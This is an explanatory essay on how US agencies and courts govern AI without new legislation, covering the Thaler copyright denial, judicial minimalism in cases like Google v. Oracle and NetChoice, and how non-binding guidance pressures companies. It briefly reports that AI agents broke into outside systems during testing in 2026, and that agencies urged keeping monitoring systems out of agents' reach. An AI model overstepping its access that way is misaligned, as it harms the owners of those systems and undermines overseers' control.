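# Governing AI through agency guidance and narrow court rulings instead of legislation

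## What does it mean to govern AI without new legislation?

In the United States, much of the law that applies to artificial intelligence comes from federal agencies and courts working with older statutes, because Congress has written few new ones. For example, on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had applied for copyright in a picture and named the AI system that made it as the sole author. The Copyright Office had refused the application in 2019 because no human had made the picture, and a federal appeals court had upheld the refusal under the Copyright Act of 1976. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) traces the refusal to the office's manual, the Compendium, under which staff reject any work that a human did not create. The office's position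 stayed in force even though Congress had passed nothing on whether a machine can be an author.

### Congress, agencies and courts

For Congress to enact a statute, the House and Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills have long needed 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and the usual shortcut, unanimous consent, fails if one senator objects.

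Agencies carry out statutes. Congress creates an agency and gives it a field and a set of powers, and the agency must stay within them. Those powers can be very broad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress wrote the ban long before anyone sold an AI product, but it covers AI products too. Some agencies also have gatekeeping power, meaning they can grant or refuse something people need, such as a copyright registration.

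A judge can decide a question only when someone brings a dispute that raises it. Federal cases start in a district court and go on appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, whose rulings bind only the lower courts in their own territory. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, they decide for themselves what the statute means.

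The Supreme Court chooses nearly all the cases it hears. The losing side asks the Court to review a lower court's decision by filing a petition for certiorari, and the justices take the case if at least four of the nine want it. They turn down the great majority, usually without giving reasons. A denial leaves the lower court's decision standing and sets no national precedent. Bomboy describes the Thaler denial as the Court agreeing with the government, but agreement can't be inferred from a denial without reasons. Chauvet and Fisher (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, more carefully write that the appeals ruling remains and that questions about AI-generated content are still unresolved.

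Judicial minimalism is the practice of deciding only what a case requires, on narrow grounds and with limited theory. The appeals court took this approach in Thaler's case. Judge Patricia Millett held that the 1976 Act requires a human author, without deciding whether the Constitution requires one too. A denial of cert also leaves questions open, but unlike a minimalist ruling, it doesn't decide any of the legal questions in the case.

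### The ladder of instruments

The federal government can act on a company through instruments of very different weight. This table runs from the most formal to the least.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What it takes to change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature | Everyone it covers | Another statute, or a ruling that it violates the Constitution |
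| Notice-and-comment rule | An agency, using powers from a statute | Everyone it covers | A new round of notice and comment, a court ruling against it, or a statute |
| Guidance | An agency, on its own | Nobody directly | A new statement from the agency |
| Enforcement order | An agency or a court, in a case against a particular company | That company | Consent of the agency or court, or a successful appeal |
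| Informal request | An official, often in the White House | Nobody | A change of mind on either side |

A notice-and-comment rule is named for a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The final rule is as binding as a statute, and the agency must repeat the same steps to repeal it. An agency can instead issue an interim rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. The Commerce Department issued one for advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, although Congress has exempted most export controls from the APA's comment procedure.

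Guidance is an agency's published statement of how it reads the law or intends to act. The agency issues it without the full rulemaking procedure, and it is not legally binding in itself. The Copyright Office's Compendium is one example. Another is a set of ten voluntary practices that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology released with two security agencies on 16 October 2026. They concern incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agencies urged developers to limit what tools and networks an agent can reach and to keep monitoring systems out of its reach. Although the two documents have the same legal status, a developer can ignore the ten practices and carry on, while an applicant who ignores the Compendium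 does not get a registration.

An enforcement order binds one company, so it can be stricter than guidance but reaches far fewer people. The process usually begins with an investigation and subpoenas, which are compulsory demands for documents or testimony. The agency may then drop the matter, sue, or negotiate a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts duties that the agency enforces, usually without admitting a violation. In October 2026 the FTC was still at the subpoena stage with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. It demanded documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with their marketing materials and privacy policies.

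The least binding tools are requests and pledges. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the accord commits companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee that reviews the auditors' findings. A company that abandoned the accord would not violate a statute by doing so, although the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise to consumers as deception.

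### Federal AI legislation in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a general AI statute or one that overrides state AI laws. The AI laws it has passed are narrow. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of a defense authorization act, set up a structure for coordinating federal AI work. It also defines AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes that definition as an example of how Congress has defined the term. Congress still regularly uses defense authorization acts to legislate on AI, and the one for 2026 has provisions on military AI.

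The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the only federal statute that places direct duties on private companies over AI-made content. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of notice. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, the Justice Department prosecutes the crime and the FTC enforces the platforms' duties, which began on 19 May 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, lists only this act under enacted legislation. Two other bills on the list had passed one chamber. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026. The KIDS Act, a child safety package that would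 require chatbots to disclose to minors that they are not people, passed the House in June.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 state laws, passed in 14 states between 2023 and 2025, with consequences for private AI developers and deployers, compared with the single federal law. This is why so much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, the power of a federal statute to override state law. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget package with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Tikhonovsky, *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*). That summer 99 senators voted against the ban, and Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, inferred from the vote that regulation would continue to differ from state to state.

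Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling several agencies to review those laws and potentially challenge them. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that governors and lawmakers of both parties objected, many of them doubting the order's legal basis. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing the rules he had warned them against.

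Proposals to preempt state AI laws returned in 2026, offered in exchange for federal duties on developers. In June two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and for three years it would bar states from specifically regulating how developers build models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

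By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none has become law. They included a "kill switch" bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Bills this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but their 56 to 44 Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump will still be able to veto bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that voters have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, that its shape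 is unclear, and that states may move faster.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for relying on agencies and courts is that AI develops faster than Congress legislates. Events in the autumn of 2026 are good evidence for this. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major customer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department issued its interim rule on chips 18 days later. The ten voluntary practices on AI agents came out within weeks of a series of disclosures in September that agents had broken into outside systems during testing.

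Of those two cases, only the chip rule is binding, because Congress had already given the Commerce Department wide powers over exports. No comparable statute covers the training and testing of AI models, so agencies could only give advice there. An agency can quickly issue binding rules where an earlier Congress has given it the power to do so.

"Slow" may also be the wrong word for Congress. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with almost no opposition. But its members disagree about whether to regulate the most capable models at all and whether to override the states, and the September bills stopped because senators objected to them. An agency that fills the gap helps Congress if Congress merely lacks time, but takes a side in an unresolved argument if Congress is divided. Much of the dispute over the whole approach is about this difference.

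Another argument for this approach is that it limits mistakes. A court that rules only on a picture with no human author avoids making mistakes in harder cases, such as a picture that a person made with heavy use of AI. Judge Millett left room for those, observing that the author can be the person who used the AI. A statute would have to decide those cases for everyone at once, while the tools are still changing.

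The argument against governing AI this way is that neither the federal judges, who hold office for life, nor the officials who write guidance are elected. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, made a version of this complaint to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Copyright Office "imports words into the Act that Congress never drafted". Conservative groups connected with the activist Phyllis Schlafly urged the justices to address the issue themselves. "Continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful," they wrote in a brief quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The objection is stronger now that people vote on the subject. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

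One reply is that voters elect the president, who appoints the heads of most agencies, and that Congress can overturn any agency's reading with a statute. This is true, but it means that policy can change when the presidency does. In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden administration directive on AI and national security, which had centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards, with a different kind of memorandum, without a vote in Congress. The other reply is that agencies are not the only ones who step in. State legislatures are elected, and they have passed most of the existing AI laws. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action against an agreement among developers to slow down. When OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, the company made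 the decision itself, which is hard to describe as either agency government or democracy.

### Four yardsticks

Whether all this works better than legislation depends on what one measures. Four yardsticks cover most of the disagreement.

Speed here means the time from when a problem appears to when there is a rule that people have to obey. Advice is not binding, so it counts for less by this measure than its publication date suggests.

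Legitimacy depends on whether the public gave decision-makers their authority, by a vote or through a statute, and whether the people affected can take part in a decision beforehand and contest it afterward. They can do both with a notice-and-comment rule but mostly cannot with a pledge signed at the White House.

Adaptability is how easily the people in charge of a rule can revise it when the facts change. Guidance is much easier to revise than statutes, but rules that are easy to revise also give less protection to people who planned around them.

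Drift occurs when a rule's practical effect changes because the world has changed and nobody has used the power to revise the rule's text. When Congress passed the Copyright Act in 1976, hardly anyone could get a picture from a computer by asking for one, and the requirement of a human author excluded almost nothing that people wanted to protect. Today anyone can produce such pictures in seconds, and the same requirement excludes all those without a human author.

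## Who decides when a court declines to?

Judges leave questions open in several ways, and the people who answer them next often don't work for an agency. Sometimes an agency does decide, as when the Copyright Office went on refusing registrations after the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

### Turning a case away

Under the rule of four, the Supreme Court hears a case if at least four justices vote to, so a denial of certiorari shows only that fewer than four wanted to hear that case at that time. Some may have thought the lower court was right. Others may have wanted more lower courts to consider the question first, or thought that the facts of the case would make it hard to resolve. A justice who thinks the ruling is wrong may also vote against hearing the case, for fear that five colleagues would uphold the ruling and make it binding nationwide.

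The lawsuit between Google and Oracle, a business software company, shows how little can be inferred from the Supreme Court's refusal to review a case. In 2014 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, held that copyright could protect a software interface that Google had copied. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in 2015. Four years later, after another trial and appeal, Google raised the same question and the Court took the case. The Court's denial in Thaler's case also doesn't prevent it from later considering whether copyright requires a human author, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

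Occasionally the Supreme Court can't hear a case because too few justices can take part. It needs six of its nine members, so when four sat out an appeal by major music publishers, a Fifth Circuit copyright ruling stayed in place, as it would have after a denial (Law360, *4 Justices Sit Out Appeal, Leaving Copyright Ruling Intact*).

### Deciding one question and assuming another

A court that takes a case can still avoid ruling on part of it. If either of two arguments would be enough for one side to win, the judges can accept one and assume, without deciding, that the other fails.

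In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether copyright covered the code that Google had copied. Google wrote millions of lines of code for its Android phone software but copied about 11,500 from Java, a programming platform that Oracle had acquired, so that programmers who knew Java's commands could keep using them. Google argued that copyright didn't cover these lines because they belonged to a "method of operation", which the Copyright Act excludes. It also argued that its copying was fair use, an exception that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Either argument would have defeated Oracle's claim. Writing for the majority, Justice Stephen Breyer cited "rapidly changing technological, economic, and business-related circumstances" as his reason for answering no more than he had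 to. He assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the lines, and held that Google had used them fairly. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had skipped the main question.

The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) describes the holding as relatively narrow, at least formally. The Supreme Court left open whether copyright covers software interfaces at all, which matters to anyone who writes a program to work with someone else's. Lower courts have had to deal with the question case by case. In 2023, for example, the Federal Circuit ruled against SAS Institute, a maker of analytics software, because the company had not shown that copyright protected the parts of its program that a rival had imitated.

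Breyer did settle who decides fair use. A jury had found for Google, and the Federal Circuit had overruled it. Breyer rejected the Federal Circuit's conclusion but agreed that juries find only the facts and judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use. His opinion left one question to the lower courts but limited their juries' power over fair use.

Two years later the Court avoided a bigger question in much the same way. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Relatives of people killed by ISIS had sued Google, Twitter and Facebook for helping the group. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned the 2015 Paris attacks, one victim's family argued that Google lost its protection when YouTube's algorithm recommended ISIS videos, because the recommendation was Google's own content. The Ninth Circuit rejected this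 argument. The companion case against Twitter concerned an attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and nobody in that case had litigated Section 230.

In the Twitter case, the justices held unanimously that the companies had not knowingly helped with the attack, since they gave ISIS no special treatment and their algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content". In a short separate opinion, they added that the claims against Google were nearly identical and would probably fail too, so they did not need to consider Section 230. They had read almost eighty outside briefs, most written because people expected a ruling on Section 230. *A No-Decision Decision*, by the lawyers Cease and Farhi (2023), calls the case a dodge and concludes that the protection lower courts had already given to recommendations stayed in place.

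The justices had good reason to be careful. Justice Elena Kagan had said at the hearing that she and her colleagues were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet." But *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), an unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, makes a strong case that the ruling was less modest than it looked. Lower courts had treated Section 230 as a threshold question, considering the rest of a claim only if the statute didn't protect the website, because the protection is meant to spare websites the lawsuit itself. By skipping that question, the justices left lower courts unsure whether they could skip it too. The justices could instead have ruled on the family's specific argument, about the thumbnail images YouTube adds to videos, without addressing algorithms in general.

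### Refusing to judge a whole law at once

Someone who thinks a law is unconstitutional can challenge it as applied to their own conduct, or on its face, meaning across everything it covers. Companies like facial challenges because one win can block a law before it takes effect. In free speech cases, the challenger has to show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones.

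The Court used this requirement in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how social media companies remove or demote posts, and the trade group NetChoice challenged both on their face. The Eleventh Circuit blocked the main parts of Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the justices threw out both rulings because the arguments had focused on Facebook's News Feed and similar services, although the laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. Justice Kagan, quoted by the National Constitution Center, wrote that theirs was "a court of review, not of first view," and the justices sent the cases back to the lower courts.

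Whether the two laws are constitutional was therefore still open. Goldman (2024) expected the cases to return to the Supreme Court and thought a final answer was probably years away. That November, the Fifth Circuit in turn sent the Texas case down to a trial judge to work out what the law covers.

Kagan's majority also said that when Facebook and YouTube choose and order the posts in their main feeds, they make expressive choices that the First Amendment protects, and that Texas could not interfere "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Samuel Alito called this part of the opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that the Court didn't need for its decision and that later courts needn't follow.

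Within two months the Third Circuit built on those remarks to answer the question from *Gonzalez*. A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her, and her mother sued. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not someone else's content, so Section 230 does not protect them. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in a suit over Facebook's algorithm, brought on behalf of the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The same kind of recommendation could now expose a company to a trial in Pennsylvania but not in Virginia. I think this is fairly good evidence for the Harvard comment's warning, although some disagreement between appeals courts is normal and can help the justices when they take up a question.

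### When nobody can sue

Federal judges hear a claim only from someone with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Otherwise they dismiss the case without deciding whether anyone broke the law. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that none of them had shown standing to seek an injunction, and left open when such pressure violates the First Amendment. President Trump addressed the question next, issuing an order on his first day back in office that forbade federal officials to abridge Americans' speech. The order governs his own administration, and a later president can withdraw it.

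Standing also matters to what happened after *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). A 2024 statute made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless the app left Chinese control. The Supreme Court took the case on 18 December, heard it on 10 January and upheld the law a week later. The justices repeated Justice Felix Frankfurter's 1944 warning, about airplanes and radio, that judges should take care not to "embarrass the future". They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration.

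In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought earlier cases left no doubt that it did. The government had defended the law as a way to keep Americans' data from China and to stop China from secretly shaping what people see. The Court relied on the data argument because it found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, and it did not decide how to judge a law that rests on both. The opinion would therefore be little help to a Congress that wanted to ban a foreign chatbot because of what it tells its users.

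In practice, the president decided what happened to TikTok. The statute let him extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump instead signed an order on his first day in office to keep the app running while his officials looked for a deal (Fortune, 2026). He issued five such orders in all. On 22 January 2026 the app's American business passed to a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45% (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026).

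ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026) reports that some experts doubt the deal meets the security concerns behind the law. Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* (2026), a sharply critical piece from a liberal think tank, points out that ByteDance, the Chinese parent company, will keep running the app's advertising, although the law forbids any operational relationship. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale is good enough, and possibly only TikTok has standing to object. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The narrowness of the ruling had little to do with this, since Trump would have had the same freedom if the justices had upheld the statute in the broadest terms.

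### Is leaving a question open a virtue?

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, gave the classic defense of judicial silence in a 1961 essay and a book, *The Least Dangerous Branch*, the next year. He called the techniques for not deciding the "passive virtues". They include dismissing a case for lack of standing or because it came too early or too late. These techniques let the Court stay out of a dispute that might damage it, without approving what the government had done.

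The usual example is *Naim v. Naim*. In 1956, soon after ordering schools to desegregate, the justices dismissed an appeal against Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, on the ground that the case did not properly present a federal question. That left the decision to Virginia's legislature, whose ban stayed in force until the Court struck it down in 1967.

The constitutional scholar Gerald Gunther attacked Bickel's theory in *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964). He thought the techniques were "'passive' in name and appearance only". Justices who pick whichever excuse gets them out of a case are exercising power according to what seems expedient, without being candid about it. *Naim* fits this description well, because the law of the time obliged the Court to hear the appeal.

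Congress has since removed nearly all of those obligations, so the justices can usually avoid a case by denying certiorari without giving reasons. This is one reason to agree with a SCOTUSblog essay that finds Bickel's passive virtues of little use for understanding today's Court. Gunther's objection still holds against *Gonzalez*, where the justices took the case for its question about Section 230 and then declined to answer it.

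Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, moved the argument from whether to decide to how much to decide. *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword: Leaving Things Undecided* (Sunstein, 1996) offers a qualified defense of giving the narrowest reasons that support a result, arguing that this saves judges effort and makes their mistakes rarer and less serious. Sunstein distinguished narrow rulings, which cover little beyond the facts of the case, from shallow ones, which avoid deep theory about why the law is as it is. A ruling can be one without the other. If the justices had held that Section 230 protects every recommendation by every website, simply because of how the statute defines a publisher, the ruling would have been wide but shallow.

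Sunstein later became more doubtful about narrow rulings. Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, argued that they can impose heavy burdens on the people who must decide the next cases and may produce more errors overall, so a general preference for them is no easier to defend than a general preference for broad rules. Sunstein (2013), in *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, repeated the point about small steps that pass decisions on to fallible people. In the split over recommendation algorithms, for example, the Supreme Court avoided a hard decision in 2023 that judges in at least two appeals courts then had to make.

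How much this matters depends on which court is being minimalist. Schmidt (2022), in *Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts*, distinguishes three kinds of minimalism: Bickel's advice to avoid cases, Sunstein's advice to decide them narrowly, and the idea, which he traces to the nineteenth-century scholar James Bradley Thayer, that judges should strike down a law only when it is clearly unconstitutional. He thinks most forms of minimalism suit lower courts much better than the Supreme Court. The federal appeals courts decide nearly 50,000 cases a year, while the Supreme Court issued 57 decisions in argued cases in its 2020 term. An appeals court that leaves a question open will probably see it again soon. The Supreme Court chooses its few cases largely to clarify the law, so taking a case and clarifying nothing defeats the purpose. By this standard, Judge Millett's ruling on Thaler's picture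 is easier to defend than *Gonzalez*.

In cases against agencies, a statute may even instruct courts to be minimalist. Section 706 of the APA tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and lawyers who want judges to control agencies more tightly like to quote it. Kovvali, in *The APA's Call for Judicial Minimalism*, points out that its opening words limit this duty "[t]o the extent necessary to decision". He reads them together with another section that lets a wide range of people sue agencies, and concludes that Congress gave judges more disputes to hear but let them decide only the questions needed to resolve each one.

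Kovvali wrote before *Loper Bright*, when judges still deferred to agencies. He advised a judge who rejected an agency's reading of a statute to call it unreasonable rather than declare that the statute had one clear meaning, so that the agency could try a different reading. That advice has since lost most of its usefulness. But the APA's judicial review section still begins "To the extent necessary to decision," so a judge can, for instance, set aside an agency's decision because the agency explained it badly and leave the statute's meaning for later. The agency then gets to interpret the statute first again.

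### Does silence hand power to agencies?

It does in some situations. Who gains depends mostly on who can act without a court's help.

| Situation | Who decides by default | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agency acts first, and its decision stands unless a court overturns it | The agency | Refusing to register a picture with no human author |
| Two private parties are in dispute | Lower courts, with juries finding the facts | Google and Oracle, or families suing platforms |
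| Only the executive branch can enforce a law, and nobody has standing to object | The president and the officials who answer to him | The sale of TikTok |
| No federal agency has jurisdiction | States, companies or nobody | Rules for removing posts on social media |

An agency with gatekeeping power is in the strongest position, because an applicant who disagrees has to sue and win. Thaler's challenge lasted from 2019 to 2026, and he lost. The FTC is in a weaker position when it objects to a company's practice. If the company won't settle, the agency has to bring a case, and the practice can continue until the agency gets an order. Because of *Loper Bright*, both agencies now benefit more when courts leave a question undecided, since their reading of a statute is safest before a court rules on it.

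In private disputes, agencies may offer opinions, but the parties choose which claims to bring and can settle before a judge rules. When the law is unclear, companies also make some of the decisions. The Harvard comment *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* notes that a lawsuit is expensive and deleting a post costs nothing, so a small platform that doesn't know whether Section 230 protects it has reason to delete too much. Platforms already often mistake posts from and about the Middle East for terrorist content and remove them.

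The last row covers most of what is distinctive about AI. No federal agency has the authority to license model training, so the limits on training are largely those developers set for themselves, such as OpenAI's pause in September 2026, and whatever the states can enforce. State power is also provisional. Florida and Texas passed their social media laws in 2021, and three years later the Supreme Court had still not settled whether the states could enforce them.

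Congress is not in the table because it seldom acts quickly enough to be the default decision-maker, but it can act when a court leaves a question open. In August 2020 Trump tried to restrict TikTok by executive order, and federal courts blocked the restrictions because he had exceeded his powers. He also ordered ByteDance to sell. When the company challenged that order, the D.C. Circuit paused the case in February 2021 to let the new Biden administration negotiate. Officials and the company negotiated through 2021 and 2022 but reached no agreement. Congress then passed the 2024 statute by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, a little over three years after the court paused the case.

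## How can agency guidance govern if it is not binding?

When a question falls to an agency by default, the agency can write a notice-and-comment rule, but guidance is quicker and cheaper. Nobody knows how much guidance federal agencies have issued, because nobody collects all of it. Sutherland Institute's *Federal agency 'guidance' uses a backdoor approach to avoid open public process*, an article from a conservative think tank in Utah, cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to twenty, forty or two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. Guidance doesn't have the force of law, but companies often follow it as if it did, usually for good reasons.

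### The exemption from notice and comment

The APA exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from its comment procedure, and most guidance is one or the other. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads a statute or regulation that already applies. A policy statement announces how the agency plans to use its discretion, for example which violations it will pursue first. Only a rule that has gone through the comment procedure, called a legislative rule, has the "force and effect of law", as the Supreme Court noted in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

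*Perez* was about an agency changing its interpretation. US law entitles most employees to overtime pay but exempts some administrative staff. The Labor Department advised in letters of 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall under the exemption, according to Midpage's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn*. It took the opposite view in 2006 and switched back in 2010, each time without inviting comments. The industry's trade association sued. It relied on a doctrine of the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The doctrine required notice and comment before an agency could significantly revise an interpretation it had settled on.

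All nine justices rejected the doctrine that an agency must take public comments before significantly changing its interpretation of a regulation. The APA sets the same procedure for issuing, amending and repealing a rule, so an agency that can issue an interpretation without comments can also drop it without comments. White, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*, writes that the Court's framing of the question made the answer obvious. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but described how agencies could abuse it. Judges then deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, so an agency could take comments on a vague regulation and fill in the details later by interpretation.

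Reversals like the Labor Department's can hurt people who relied on the earlier position. In this case, federal law protected employers who had followed the department's written interpretation of the overtime rules in good faith, but many other statutes offer no such protection.

### Binding rules in disguise

If an agency writes a binding rule and titles it guidance, a court can throw the document out because the agency skipped notice and comment. Judges often quote a test for whether guidance is binding from the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000).

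Under a 1990 law, large sources of air pollution need operating permits from state or local authorities, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 45 days to block any permit it objects to. A 1992 EPA rule required periodic monitoring of emissions where the underlying standard had none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page document telling states to also check whether the monitoring in existing standards was good enough. A single test, for example, would not be enough. Power companies and trade groups for the chemical and oil industries objected in court that states would be rewriting those standards at the EPA's request, without the required procedures. The agency replied that the court could not review the document because it was not binding.

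Judge Raymond Randolph looked at how the agency used the document. He wrote that guidance is "for all practical purposes 'binding'" if, for example, the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to expect the agency to reject permits that don't follow the guidance. The EPA had conceded that its position on the main issue was settled, and its field staff had to apply that position. The document ended with a paragraph disclaiming any legal effect, but the court dismissed this as boilerplate and set the guidance aside.

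Randolph called the pattern familiar. Congress passes a broad statute, the agency issues broad regulations, and over the years the agency expands a few words in a regulation into hundreds of pages of memoranda. He wrote, "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation."

Companies rarely get as far as these did, because a court normally reviews only an agency's final action. A final action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. An agency can argue that guidance never meets the second condition because it binds nobody.

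The EPA has repeatedly argued that courts should not review its guidance, with mixed results. The D.C. Circuit (2011) rejected the agency's jurisdictional objections in a case about ozone guidance and struck the guidance down. But the D.C. Circuit (2020) dismissed a challenge to another EPA document on air pollution because the officials who issue permits remained free to disregard it. Agency lawyers can conclude from these cases that courts are less likely to review guidance that says "may" instead of "must" and leaves the officials who apply it some choice, even if everyone ends up following it.

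### Why people follow it anyway

Much of what is known about how guidance works outside the courtroom comes from Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale. For the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, he interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation, including current and former officials, industry lawyers and executives, and representatives of advocacy groups. His *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* examines the claim that agencies follow guidance rigidly and so pressure companies to do the same. It concentrates on documents that officially leave everyone free to act otherwise. Policy statements clearly belong in that group, but Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that court decisions and officials were inconsistent and confused about whether interpretive rules do too.

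In his own summary for the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, Parrillo writes that the complaints often have a factual basis. The pressure is strongest where a company needs approval in advance. An applicant for a permit or a drug approval may be right about the law, but it loses a month of sales for every month it spends arguing. Companies that an agency inspects repeatedly face a different pressure. The regulations can be so detailed that nobody complies perfectly, and a company that follows even optional advice builds goodwill with the agency in case an inspector finds a violation.

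An agency without the power to approve products in advance or regular inspections can still investigate companies. Even a company that expects to win has to pay lawyers and hand over documents, and in some industries losing would be ruinous. A hospital excluded from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, may have to close. Compliance staff also tend to argue within their companies for doing what the agency recommends. Following guidance offers some protection too, since an agency is unlikely to pursue a company for taking the agency's advice.

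Parrillo attributes officials' rigidity in applying guidance mainly to ordinary pressures on an office that has to treat people alike, rather than to attempts to make law by stealth. When an official lets one company depart from the guidance, its competitors want the same treatment or complain of favoritism. Considering each request also takes time that the office may not have, and a junior official who sticks to the text is less likely to be criticized. If Parrillo is right, stricter court tests for disguised rules will not change much, because they will not remove these pressures.

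Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, thought in-depth interviews suited a subject as fluid as guidance. Interviews are better at showing how the pressure works than how common it is, and some interviewees represent companies that would like less of it. But the finding that pressure depends on an agency's other powers would explain why the Copyright Office's manual constrains applicants much more than the ten voluntary practices on AI agents constrain developers.

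### What judges do with an agency's reading

When a case reaches court, the judge decides how much weight to give the agency's reading of the law. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), that depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives its view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

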